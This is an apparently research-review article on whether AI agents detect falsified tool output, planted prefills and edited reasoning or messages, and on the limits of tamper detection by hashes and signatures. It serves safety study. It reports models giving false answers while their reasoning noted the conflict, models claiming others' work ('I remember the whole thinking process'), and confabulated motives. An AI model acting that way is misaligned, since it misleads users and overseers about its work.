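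Kaynar and colleagues also found that incomplete data was especially harmful. Agents gave confident false answers in up to 38% of runs when a fault returned only part of the data, but they tended to admit that they had failed when they were denied access. Models have similar difficulty with deletions in documents. A separate monitor that checked the agents against their tools' output reduced confident false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs.

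### Noticing without warning the user

The largest of these studies, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), let 14 models search the web and used software to replace the correct answer in the results with a false one. The false answer was plausible, invented or unrelated. For a question about Germany's chancellor, these were Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor; Teslan Fengrave, a made-up name; and "11". On average, the models repeated plausible falsehoods 68.0% of the time, invented names or values 36.9% and unrelated answers 12.6%.

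Trusting a search result over memory is often sensible, because the search may be more recent. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked at questions that a model had answered correctly without searching. The models still switched to the plausible falsehood in 56.4% of those cases. Without searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, a fact that no recent news could change, but several named a monkey called Albert II after reading the altered results. Stronger models did better, but on 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still repeated 48.9% to 59.3% of the plausible falsehoods they saw and abandoned 33.3% to 40.0% of their correct answers.

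When models passed on false content from a search or a calculation, only 4.2% of their answers included a warning. Muse Glimmer 30B wrote most of those warnings, and without that model the rate was 1.5%. These figures exclude answers in which a model rejected the false content, so they don't measure how often models remark on a problem overall.

Models sometimes notice a contradiction in their reasoning but still give the false version without warning the user. Yang and colleagues also falsified the output of a tool that ran calculations. In runs where Qwen3 235B gave the false result as its answer, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 96.0% of the time and the correct value 64.2% of the time, but it warned the user only 6.9% of the time. Some of those conflicts concerned rounding or formatting. The OpenAI models they examined mentioned conflicts much less often, but only summaries of their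 reasoning were available.

In three open models, a simple classifier could use internal activations to tell true calculation results from false ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.993. Half of the false results had the wrong sign, which may have made the task easier. Even so, the activations contained information that the models often didn't use.

The source of a number also seems to affect whether models accept it. Six models adopted a false calculation 40.2% of the time when it came from a tool, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output. The two set-ups differed in other ways, including whether the model could call the tool, so this doesn't prove that trust in the tool was the cause. For search results, the adoption rates were almost the same.

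Prompts only slightly reduced how often the six models adopted false answers from searches. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered the rate from 75.4% to 70.0%. Telling them to compare the results with their own knowledge lowered it to 67.6%, but also lowered their accuracy with genuine results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

### Checking again with the same tool

An agent that doubts a result can run the query again, but the same source may repeat the error. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested this with agents that answered questions about small data tables. Software altered the tool's output but left the tables correct. In one example, Store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, but the tool attributed it to Store A. Checking whether the amount was reasonable would not have revealed the error, because only the store was wrong.

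Across 118 tasks, falsified results lowered the success rates of three agents built on a GPT model by 26 to 39 percentage points. The size of the drop varied between models. On a set of numerical tasks in one software framework, the success rate fell from 100% to 32% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 100% to 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Tao and Yin then compared ways of checking, using Claude Haiku 4.5. A single attempt succeeded on 89% of the tasks with falsified results. Starting again from scratch raised this to 100%, whereas asking a second run to verify the first answer raised it only to 90%. But the software had falsified just one result per task, so the second run could read the correct data. The first answer may also have biased the run checking it.

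A smaller experiment separated the effect of how agents checked their work from the effect of the data they received. When the second run received correct data, agents that started again were right 48 times out of 48, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right 47 times. When all the relevant data in the second run was false too, neither group was ever right.

Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which the software could falsify any result, including those of later checks. In 101 of them, the agent looked at the data again and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check had returned falsified data.

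## Changes to the model's own earlier messages and reasoning

An agent also relies on its own earlier messages, which the application sends back as text at every step, so someone can tamper with those too. If an accounts agent writes "I have not yet paid invoice 112" and someone deletes "not yet" before the next step, the agent will then read that it has paid the invoice.

A model might find changes to its own earlier messages and reasoning more easily than changes to a stranger's contract, because it could detect a phrase it would never use or an opinion it wouldn't express. Textual critics need an author's other works to make such judgments, whereas a model's habits are built into it.

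### Labels and authorship

A message's role label is the most obvious sign of who wrote it. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 25 open models the same text labelled as the model's own message, the user's or the system's, and asked who had written it. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you", meaning the model itself, with a probability of 0.77 when the label was its own and at most 0.07 otherwise. Seven of the 25 could make this distinction, and all seven also represented text differently inside the network when it carried their own label. When the researchers overwrote that difference in six models, the models stopped saying they had written the text.

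The text didn't have to come from the model, so these models were recognising the label rather than their own writing. Recognising the label doesn't help them detect tampering, because a planted message carries the same label as a genuine one.

A model can't remember writing a text, so to detect a planted message it has to judge whether the message reads like something it would write. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, calls this "amnesic authorship attribution grounded in distributional regularities rather than recall".

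*Represented but misread* (2026) reports that models are poor even at the broader task of judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Each model's errors lean in one direction, but the direction varies between models. Two of the models tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written the AI texts. The paper argues that training a model to be an assistant leaves the relevant information inside it but changes how the model turns that information into an answer.

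### Planted preferences

The most detailed study of edited messages is *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, from June 2026. The researchers used trivial questions, such as whether to drink from a ceramic mug or a glass tumbler, because a model may object to a planted message that says it wants to take over the world without detecting that it didn't write the message. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept it only if the model chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 652 of the 1,527 questions.

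The researchers then planted text as the beginning of the model's reasoning, as the first 25 or so words of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final answer. In the main test, the planted text argued for the option the model didn't prefer. The model being tested had written this text on request, so the style was fairly close to its own.

The researchers measured detection and resistance. To measure detection, they told the model afterwards that someone might have inserted text, and asked it to answer only "me" or "not me". To measure resistance, they had GPT-5 judge whether the model's final choice differed from the planted one. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5.

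| Where the text was planted | Flagged | Flagged but went along with it | Reverted without flagging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus never denied writing its genuine text in about 650 questions, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as roughly 0.5%. If one message in 1,000 were tampered with, a detector with that false-alarm rate and 35% recall would be right in only about 7% of the cases it flagged.

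Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged more than Opus did: 89% of planted reasoning and 66% of planted openings. It also disowned 2.6% of its genuine openings and 4.0% of its genuine earlier replies. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, flagged almost nothing. (Each model had its own set of questions, so these comparisons are approximate.)

The wording of the question had a large effect. When the researchers asked Opus whether it had written every word, without mentioning planted text, it did worse in all three places. It did better when they let it reason before answering or described what to look for. Under the strongest prompting, it detected 95% of planted reasoning. Planted text in its earlier replies remained harder to detect, with a balanced accuracy of about 70% at best.

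In 97% of the cases where Opus flagged planted reasoning, it cited something odd about the structure, usually the visible tag that opened the reasoning. The researchers couldn't edit Claude's native reasoning, so they put the planted reasoning in its visible reply, where Opus rarely reasons about casual questions. But the tag probably doesn't fully explain how Opus recognised planted reasoning, because the untampered examples printed in the paper have the same tag, and Opus could still tell tampered from untampered reasoning with a balanced accuracy of 96%.

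Opus usually cited the style of a planted opening or a claim in it that an AI couldn't truthfully make. For example, it disowned a stated preference for chewy gummies because it has no sense of taste.

When the system prompt warned Opus that someone might have inserted text, its detection rate rose by 24 to 28 percentage points, and it went along with the planted choice less often. But in untampered conversations with an earlier reply, the warning also raised the share in which Opus abandoned its previous choice from 1% to 12%.

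### Style and preference

To separate the effect of style from that of opinion, the researchers had other models rewrite the planted text in their own styles without changing its argument. They also compared text that opposed the model's preference with text that supported it. The next table shows how much each kind of mismatch multiplied the odds of each reaction. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying them by 4.7 would raise a 10% chance to about 34%.)

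| Model | Flagging: another model's style | Flagging: opposing preference | Reverting: another model's style | Reverting: opposing preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

An unfamiliar style made the Claude models much more likely to flag the text, but had little consistent effect on whether they went along with it. An opposing preference made every model much more likely to revert to its usual answer. Gemini 3 Flash was the exception on flagging, reacting to the preference but not the style.

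A model can therefore revert simply because it still prefers the other option. In one trial, the researchers planted a reply in which Opus chose a manicured lawn. When asked for its final answer, Opus switched to a wildflower garden and invented a motive for the planted choice, saying that its "first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued".

When the researchers planted reasoning about serious questions of ethics and AI safety, Opus reverted 86.8% of the time, compared with 48.7% for trivial questions, but its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. In one trial, the planted reply was that waking a niece for school is wrong because children need sleep. Opus reversed this and added that its first response "was overthinking it to an absurd degree". It treated the planted text as its own mistake, much as smaller models apologised for random words that software had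 put in their answers.

Some models that seemed unable to detect planted text did detect it when its style was strange enough. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1.0% of text in shouting capitals and 33.3% in pirate dialect, but 95.7% in a babyish internet style full of words like "h-hewwo". DeepSeek V3 flagged none of 2,076 texts in pirate dialect. These rates aren't directly comparable with the main results, because extreme styles may lead a model to treat the conversation as a game.

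### Records of an agent's work

The researchers also tested longer records, which are closer to what an agent would reread. In 500 of them, an AI agent had done something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or gaining access to data without permission. When the researchers presented these actions as the model's own and asked about them, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" in 88% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret because the researchers had no genuine records of Opus behaving this way, so they couldn't check whether it would answer "not me" to those too.

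For harmless records, the researchers could compare a model's own work with that of others. The results depended heavily on the kind of record and the wording of the question. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80.0% with one wording and 52.2% with another that invited it to reason first. On ordinary chats, its accuracy was close to chance with every wording. GPT-5.2, by contrast, scored up to 74.0% on chats but no more than 58.2% on SWE-bench.

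Some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. After reading a record in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had repaired a program, Gemini claimed the repair and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process." An agent that judges authorship this way will be slow to suspect a false entry reporting that a task went well. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, denied making most of its own successful repairs.

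In other cases, hidden tags gave away the author. Inspect, the software that stored and reloaded the records, had accidentally added them to messages by GPT-5.2. The models could see the tags, though people reading the records in Inspect's viewer couldn't. Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence, writing that "I would not insert hidden tracking data into my responses to users." On chats, its attribution rate (apparently the share of records that it disowned) was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. The tags are evidence that a record has passed through other software, but a model can recognise them without knowing anything about its own writing.

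### When nobody asks

The rates so far come from asking a model directly whether it wrote something. To test for unprompted remarks, the researchers had 14 models continue conversations, which produced 38,808 continuations. They had replaced one of the assistant's messages in most of the conversations and left the rest unchanged as a control. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations, in both the altered and the control conversations.

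The models sometimes ignored obvious changes. In a conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers replaced one message with a passage about LangChain, a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100% when asked to rate it, but when asked only to continue, it kept discussing the denier and didn't mention LangChain. Ignoring a stray passage can be sensible and helpful, but it leaves the user unaware that someone has changed the record.

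Opus 4.5 occasionally objected to the earlier messages. In one conversation, a planted message showed the assistant boasting about committing fraud, and Opus replied that the earlier responses were "not things I would actually say". It may have been reacting more to the content than to the style. When Opus continued the 500 records of serious wrongdoing, it acknowledged without prompting in about 48% of cases that the earlier actions were wrong. Most models did so in less than 10% of cases.

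When asked to tell replaced messages from original ones in the same conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. GPT-4o scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. But the conversations came from public datasets, so the models had written neither the original messages nor most of the replacements. The test therefore mainly measured whether the models could notice a break in style, not whether they could recognise their own writing.

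The localisation scores from this experiment, which roughly reversed the ranking, should also be treated with some caution. The researchers usually replaced the whole message, so a model that marked every sentence would usually get a perfect score. In one example where all 13 sentences were foreign, Claude Sonnet 4 marked one. A low score may therefore mean that a model picked out only the oddest sentence.

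*Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by four of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues), also found that the ability was inconsistent and shallow, and that models rarely expressed it spontaneously.

### Edited chains of thought

Napa and colleagues, also writing in June 2026, studied edits to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They tested four open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) on science questions, general-knowledge questions and competition mathematics. In half the cases, they changed the reasoning by deleting its second half, replacing all of it with another model's reasoning, or inserting an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest.

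Without a warning, the models performed at chance and did not comment on missing or replaced reasoning. When they were warned that someone might have modified the reasoning and asked for a yes-or-no verdict, their accuracy was still only modestly above 50%, and the difference was often not statistically significant. Even with half of the reasoning removed, most results on the science and general-knowledge questions were no better than chance.

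To test whether a model detects changes better while it is still reasoning, the researchers altered the first half of the reasoning and had the model continue from there, noting anything suspicious. Accuracy was usually no better than when the model judged finished reasoning, and sometimes it was below 50%.

The irrelevant sentence was the easiest change to detect. Accuracy fell well below 50% when the inserted sentence was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step. A model that always answered "no" would have scored 50%, so something besides missed changes may have lowered the score, such as replies without a clear verdict.

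In the localisation results given earlier, the models likewise often found the irrelevant sentence but almost never a paraphrased or deleted step.

The rare successes show that the text sometimes contained clues to the tampering. In one case, Kimi noticed that the reasoning went through options A to G in order and then skipped to I, so the discussion of H must have been missing. In another, it found a paraphrased step because "Option D suggests" broke a pattern in which every other step used "This means". Textual critics use similar arguments. Both depend on unusually regular reasoning, since a missing step is much harder to notice in a text that follows no fixed order.

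### Does a model know its own reasoning?

Napa and colleagues tested this directly by giving each model reasoning that a different model had written, again with half of it deleted or an irrelevant sentence inserted. If models had special knowledge of their own reasoning, they should have been better at spotting changes to it than changes to another model's. On the general-knowledge questions, none of the four models was significantly better with its own reasoning, and GPT-OSS and Kimi were slightly more accurate on other models' reasoning.

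This is evidence against a large advantage, but the test could easily have missed a small one. With 200 questions in each condition, a difference of less than about ten percentage points could be due to chance. A missing half or a sentence about the Amazon is also easy for any reader to notice, so familiarity with the author's habits might not help much.

Replacing a model's entire reasoning with another model's is a better test of whether it can recognize its own habits, because the replacement may be coherent. Accuracy on this test was also only slightly above chance. When Qwen did catch a replacement, it relied on errors that anyone could have checked, such as, in one case, a mix-up of the question's answer options.

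These results look much worse than Opus 4.5's 95%, but the studies differ in several ways. Napa and colleagues tested only open models, because outsiders can't edit the native reasoning of the strongest commercial ones. Open models also did poorly in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, where an earlier DeepSeek model and a Qwen model flagged almost nothing. In the Opus test, the planted text contradicted a settled preference of the model's, but models have no such preference about the answer to a chemistry problem. Opus's best result also came when it was asked only about tampering and had time to think, while some models in Napa and colleagues' study had to solve a problem at the same time.

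The Claude models' sensitivity to style is some evidence that they know how they write. It isn't conclusive, because the model had written a continuation after each planted passage and could have noticed the change in style without knowing which style was its own. The researchers would also need to show that Claude recognises Claude's writing better than another equally capable model does. In the earlier experiment with edited stories, models located changes to their own stories more often than chance, but an unusual plot or style could explain that too.

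### A word the model didn't choose

A model could also detect tampering by working out what it had been about to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this on several Claude models. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically said it was an accident.

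The models could have reached this answer by rereading the conversation and judging that "bread" was an unlikely reply, or by consulting their internal state from just before the reply, which contained a prediction of the next word. To find out which, Lindsey added the pattern that represents "bread" to the model's activations while it read the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

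Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and forced words, and used the pattern for an unrelated word as a control to show that the effect depended on matching the forced word. Adding the "bread" pattern after the reply, during the follow-up question, didn't have a similar effect. This suggests that Opus was checking the word against its earlier internal state. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in many of the other models.

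The model wouldn't need to remember writing the reply to do this, because when an application sends back a conversation, the model processes the text before the reply again and can again predict what should follow. But the method should work only if the planted text is unlikely. The model can easily reject a random word, but changing "30 days" to "90 days" might leave a sentence it could well have written. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable, and the wording of the follow-up question included the possibility of an accident.

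A model may also deny intending a reply for reasons unrelated to its earlier internal state. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open models Lindsey's question after forcing them to begin answering harmful requests. Among replies where the forced opening had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended 25.3% on average. When they denied intending a reply, they mostly cited safety or their duty to refuse. They may have been judging whether the reply was acceptable rather than whether they had intended it.

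Qwen3-14B showed the largest difference between forced and natural replies, claiming 12.7% of its forced replies and about 87% of its natural ones. The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters either showed little difference or claimed a higher share of forced replies than natural ones.

Nguyen and colleagues then asked Qwen3-14B about the same replies, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" It almost always answered no, whether the reply was forced or natural. The model would call a reply unintended, but it didn't attribute the reply to anyone else.

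## What the text alone cannot show

Every method so far relies on a trace in the text, such as a contradiction, an anachronism or an improbable word, and a careful forger may leave none. A detector given only the document has a mathematical limit on how well it can do, which a better model cannot exceed.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Let *P* be the distribution of genuine documents, which gives each possible document its probability of turning up as a genuine one, and let *Q* be the same for tampered documents. If half the documents are genuine and half are tampered, the accuracy of any detector is at most

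½ + TV(*P*, *Q*)/2.

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to the same set of documents. It ranges from 0 to 1. The earlier limit on telling trusted from untrusted text also uses TV, and is the same formula written in terms of errors.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the limit for detectors of machine-written essays, but the argument works for any two sources. The best possible detector knows both distributions and always picks the source more likely to have produced the document in front of it. It errs when the less likely source was the real one, so each document *x* adds

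½ min{*P*(*x*), *Q*(*x*)}

to its error rate. Over all documents, this adds up to half the overlap between the distributions, and TV is 1 minus the overlap.

Suppose that some contracts differ only in their payment deadline.

| Deadline | Share of genuine contracts | Share of tampered contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 20% |
| 60 days | 30% | 30% |
| 90 days | 10% | 50% |

The largest gap is 40 percentage points, so TV is 0.4 and the ceiling is 70%. A detector reaches that ceiling by calling 30-day contracts genuine and 90-day contracts tampered. It can only guess on 60-day contracts, because that deadline is equally common in both groups. If the forger chose deadlines in the same proportions as honest drafters, TV would be 0 and no detector could do better than chance. A forgery can sound natural without matching those proportions, since a 90-day deadline reads well but is rare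 in genuine contracts.

When tampering is rare, a detector can get very high accuracy by calling everything genuine, but the same ceiling on balanced accuracy applies however rare tampering is. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) states this limit in another form: a detector's recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The difference may be much smaller. To keep the false positive rate at 1% in this example, a detector could flag only one in ten of the 90-day contracts, giving it a recall of 5%.

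Nobody can calculate the ceiling for real contracts, because nobody knows *P* or *Q*. Schnell points out that there isn't even a single distribution of human writing, since writing varies with the genre, the writer and much else. We therefore can't use the formula to tell how close today's detectors are to the ceiling.

More documents can raise the limit. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) explains that the distance between two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. Suppose an auditor has 20 contracts from one clerk, who has altered either all of them or none. An unaltered set would have two 90-day deadlines on average, and an altered set would have ten. If the auditor flagged any set with six or more, the auditor would be right about 98% of the time. But the words of one long contract don't count as independent samples.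 *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the same caution about the tokens of a document.

### A total that adds up again

A trace of tampering can take little work to remove. In the FIND benchmark's school enrolment table, the rows in the 2019–20 column add up to 5,208, but the printed total is 5,155. A forger could make them match by lowering the elementary school figure by 53.

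| | 2019–20 in FIND | 2019–20 after the second change | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-kindergarten | 180 | 180 | 176 |
| Elementary | 1,507 | 1,454 | 1,431 |
| Middle | 1,174 | 1,174 | 1,103 |
| Junior high | 838 | 838 | 820 |
| High school | 1,509 | 1,509 | 1,517 |
| Sum of the rows | 5,208 | 5,155 | 5,047 |
| Printed total | 5,155 | 5,155 | 5,047 |

The columns for the other years already add up, so no arithmetic error remains in the table. The false figure, 1,454, also fits the trend better than the original, 1,507. Elementary enrolment in the next three years was 1,431, 1,419 and 1,400, so the yearly falls are 23, 12 and 19 with the false figure and 76, 12 and 19 with the original. A reader looking for odd jumps would be more likely to question the original.

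Other parts of the document could still expose the change. The district might state its spending per pupil, its pupil-teacher ratio or the percentage by which enrolment fell, and a reader could recalculate each of these. The forger would have to find and adjust all of them, including the rounding. If the document has no such figures, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the previous year's disclosure or the state's enrolment count. When building FIND, Lovering and colleagues excluded errors that need this kind of outside check.

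### Why cuts are harder to find

Ordinary software can easily find a deletion if it has both versions of a document. Fu and colleagues note that a simple program could solve all of AbsenceBench, their 2025 test for missing lines. They also found that models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single cut would be hard to catch.

Scores on AbsenceBench have since improved. *Croissant Tasks*, a May 2026 paper about a standard format for describing AI tests, includes a rerun of the test with Claude Sonnet 4 and a table comparing that model with an earlier Claude model from the original study.

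| Missing lines from | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4 (2026 rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Poems | 72.7% | 98.6% |
| Number sequences | 96.0% | 100% |
| Code changes | 40.0% | 44.7% |
| Average F1 | 69.6% | 81.1% |

The low score on code came almost entirely from false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 found 99.9% of the missing lines, but it listed about 13 lines per example when fewer than four were missing, so its precision was 28.8%. The comparison between the two models is approximate. The first full run went badly on long prompts, so the researchers repeated it in batches and checked the output before reporting these scores. Claude Sonnet 4 is also an old model now.

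Someone who receives a tampered contract usually has only the shortened version, and a contract with no penalty for late payment is an ordinary contract. A reader has to work out what ought to be there from similar documents or from something the forger forgot to remove. The enrolment table may contain a clue of the second kind. The sentence above it refers to figures for "the last five school years", but the table printed by Lovering and colleagues has four, though they may have dropped a column to fit the page. A forger who had cut a year could also have removed the clue by changing "five" to "four".

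Researchers have worked on this harder version of the task since at least 2020, when Zhang, Huang and colleagues asked models to find where a sentence was missing from a story (*Narrative Incoherence Detection*). A later prompt for the same task, in *MLD-EA* (2024), specifies that the first and last sentences are always present. But someone tampering with a contract could remove its final clause, which would leave no break between two sentences for a model to find.

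Models struggle to detect omissions even when they have a source that shows what a document should contain. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this with clinical notes and transcripts of the consultations they described. It compared eight ways of asking a model to score a note, with reasoning switched off, and measured how often a flawed note scored below a correct copy. Counting ties as half, guessing would give 50%. The flawed note scored lower in 79% to 94% of cases when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

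The researchers got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both still missed most of the notes with omissions. For a contract, the list would have to come from another source, such as a standard template or the emails in which the parties agreed on the terms.

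Removing a fact completely is also hard. About a third of the facts in the clinical notes appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, 71 passed the researchers' checks. The other 55 failed mostly because the fact survived somewhere or the note no longer read naturally, and a hurried forger could make the same mistakes.

A user can't tell from a model's answer whether someone has cut the evidence for it. *SELD* (2026) deleted key sentences from the material that models used to answer questions. When this made a question unanswerable from the text, models that had answered it correctly with the full text still gave the same answer 18.3% to 22.4% of the time. They may have guessed or relied on memory.

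### What three loan reviewers noticed

People also miss careful edits. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors. AI agents made 134 forged PDFs from 47 genuine financial documents belonging to one of the researchers, including bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms. The agents replaced the owner's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three invented loan applicants but left every amount, date and balance unchanged.

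Each reviewer received one applicant's files and did an ordinary review, which included reporting any doubts about authenticity. The researchers didn't say they had altered anything, but they knowingly left in some mistakes made by the editing software, such as an account number that differed between two parts of the same statement.

The reviewers raised a concern in 17 of their 132 judgements. In 14 of the 132 (10.6%), the concern was about something the editing had changed. How often this happened depended on where the mismatch was.

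| Mismatched numbers | Files judged | Real edit noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39.1%) |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6.4%) |
| None | 31 | 0 |

No reviewer identified an edit by its appearance. In seven files, a reviewer reported cropped-looking transactions or uneven backgrounds, but the genuine statements had them too. All three reviewers overlooked, or never saw, the real owner's name in the bookmarks of some pay stubs.

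The mismatches between files were probably harder because a reviewer had to remember a number from one document while reading another. Nobody noticed that the accounts on the bank statements and payslips disagreed. The reviewers may not have had much time to look, either. The advertisement described a task of one to three hours for $25 or $30, which would allow at most about four minutes per file. (The researchers did not record the actual time.)

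This study is too small to give a detection rate for the profession. It included no untouched files, so it can't measure false alarms. One author alone decided which concerns matched a real edit, and the authors work for a company that sells tools for detecting document fraud. The study also doesn't show whether people or models are better at detecting tampering, because no model reviewed the same files. The models in FIND were asked to look for errors, while these reviewers had an ordinary job.

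The software could easily have used one consistent replacement for each number, which would have removed every clue that the reviewers correctly identified. The reviewers might then have found other clues, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Hashes and digital signatures

External evidence gives the detector more to examine, which changes the two distributions it has to tell apart, but the mathematical limit still applies. The simplest example is a hash, a short string computed from a file of any length (64 characters in the widely used SHA-256 format). Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and the hash function is designed to make it infeasible to find another file with the same one. If the school district had published the hash of its disclosure, anyone could have recomputed it and discovered that the file had changed, even though the table added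 up.

A matching hash proves only that the file is identical to the one somebody hashed. It doesn't identify the author, and it can't reveal tampering that happened before the file was hashed. The reader also has to get the hash from somewhere the forger can't change it, because a forger who controls the web page can replace both the file and the hash. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering either, since saving a PDF again in another program usually changes its hash.

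An application could use hashes to detect changes to a model's own earlier messages. It would store a hash of each message when the model wrote it, then check the message against that hash before sending it back to the model. This check would catch a deleted "not yet" every time, without the model having to recognise its own style.

A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly this content, but not that the content is true. If a clerk lowered the enrolment figure before the district signed the disclosure, the signature would be valid even though the number was false. Someone who stole the key could also sign a forgery.

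An unsigned document may still be genuine, as most ordinary letters and contracts are. A missing signature is suspicious only if the issuer always signs, because a forger may have removed it. Even a signed PDF can have material hidden from the reader in its internal structure. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research on hiding and replacing content in signed PDFs.

The C2PA specification, a current standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (version 2.4, April 2026), applies signatures to a file's history. Schnell cites it as an example of a signed record that accompanies a text and gives evidence of how it was produced. But Schnell adds that a valid signature doesn't establish that the recorded history is true or complete. If an editor pasted in a paragraph written elsewhere, the record might show the pasting but not where the paragraph came from.

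A language model usually can't check any of this by reading. Many applications extract the text from a PDF and send only that, and the signature covers the original file, not the extracted words. Software has to verify the file first and then give the model the result.

### Version histories

A version history records what changed between one saved copy and the next, and often who changed it and when. Lovering and colleagues found real inconsistencies by comparing successive versions of published research papers and looking for errors that the authors had corrected. This method found only errors that somebody had noticed. A history also can't show changes made before the first saved version or outside the system, and an administrator may be able to rewrite it. It doesn't show which version is true either. A recorded change from 1,507 to 1,454 could be fraud or the correction of a miscount.

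An incomplete record can make a model worse at noticing a problem. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with the RFC Editor's index, the official record of which internet standards have been replaced and by what. Models reviewed answers that cited a standard and had to catch any that cited one already replaced by a newer standard. They saw the title, date and abstract of both the old standard and the new one. In some tests they also saw a line from the index. For 24 of the replaced standards, the researchers had deleted the entry about the replacement, so the line wrongly showed the old standard as still in force.

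| Model | Errors caught from the texts alone | Errors caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

When the record was correct, the models caught nearly every error, but so would a program that just looked up the entry. Rewording the faulty line as "no replacement recorded", which was literally true, didn't help. With a warning that the record was incomplete, every model except Gemma caught most of the errors it had missed because of the faulty line, but the warning also led to some false alarms. These documents were out of date rather than tampered with, but someone who could delete an entry from a version record might mislead a model in the same way.

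### Independent copies

Comparing a document with another copy shows exactly where they differ, including where someone has cut a passage, but it doesn't show which copy is right. If the forger altered the district's disclosure before anyone downloaded it, every later copy will contain the same false number.

Copies of a figure can also differ without tampering. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) describes an AI agent that searched the web for figures from company reports. It scored zero on 38 of 50 questions, typically because it found the right company but the wrong figure. Companies restate their accounts, and websites adjust old figures in different ways. One company's filing gave a loss of $0.12 per share, while the web gave $30.92, because the company had since merged its shares into a smaller number. A checker that treated every such difference as tampering would raise many false alarms.

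The best copy for comparison comes directly from the issuer. Ren and colleagues recommend that, when a decision depends on where a document came from, lenders confirm records with the bank or employer or fetch account information through a trusted channel. Such checks would have exposed all 134 of their forgeries, including the 31 judged files with no mismatched numbers, because the applicants were invented and no bank or employer had issued their documents.
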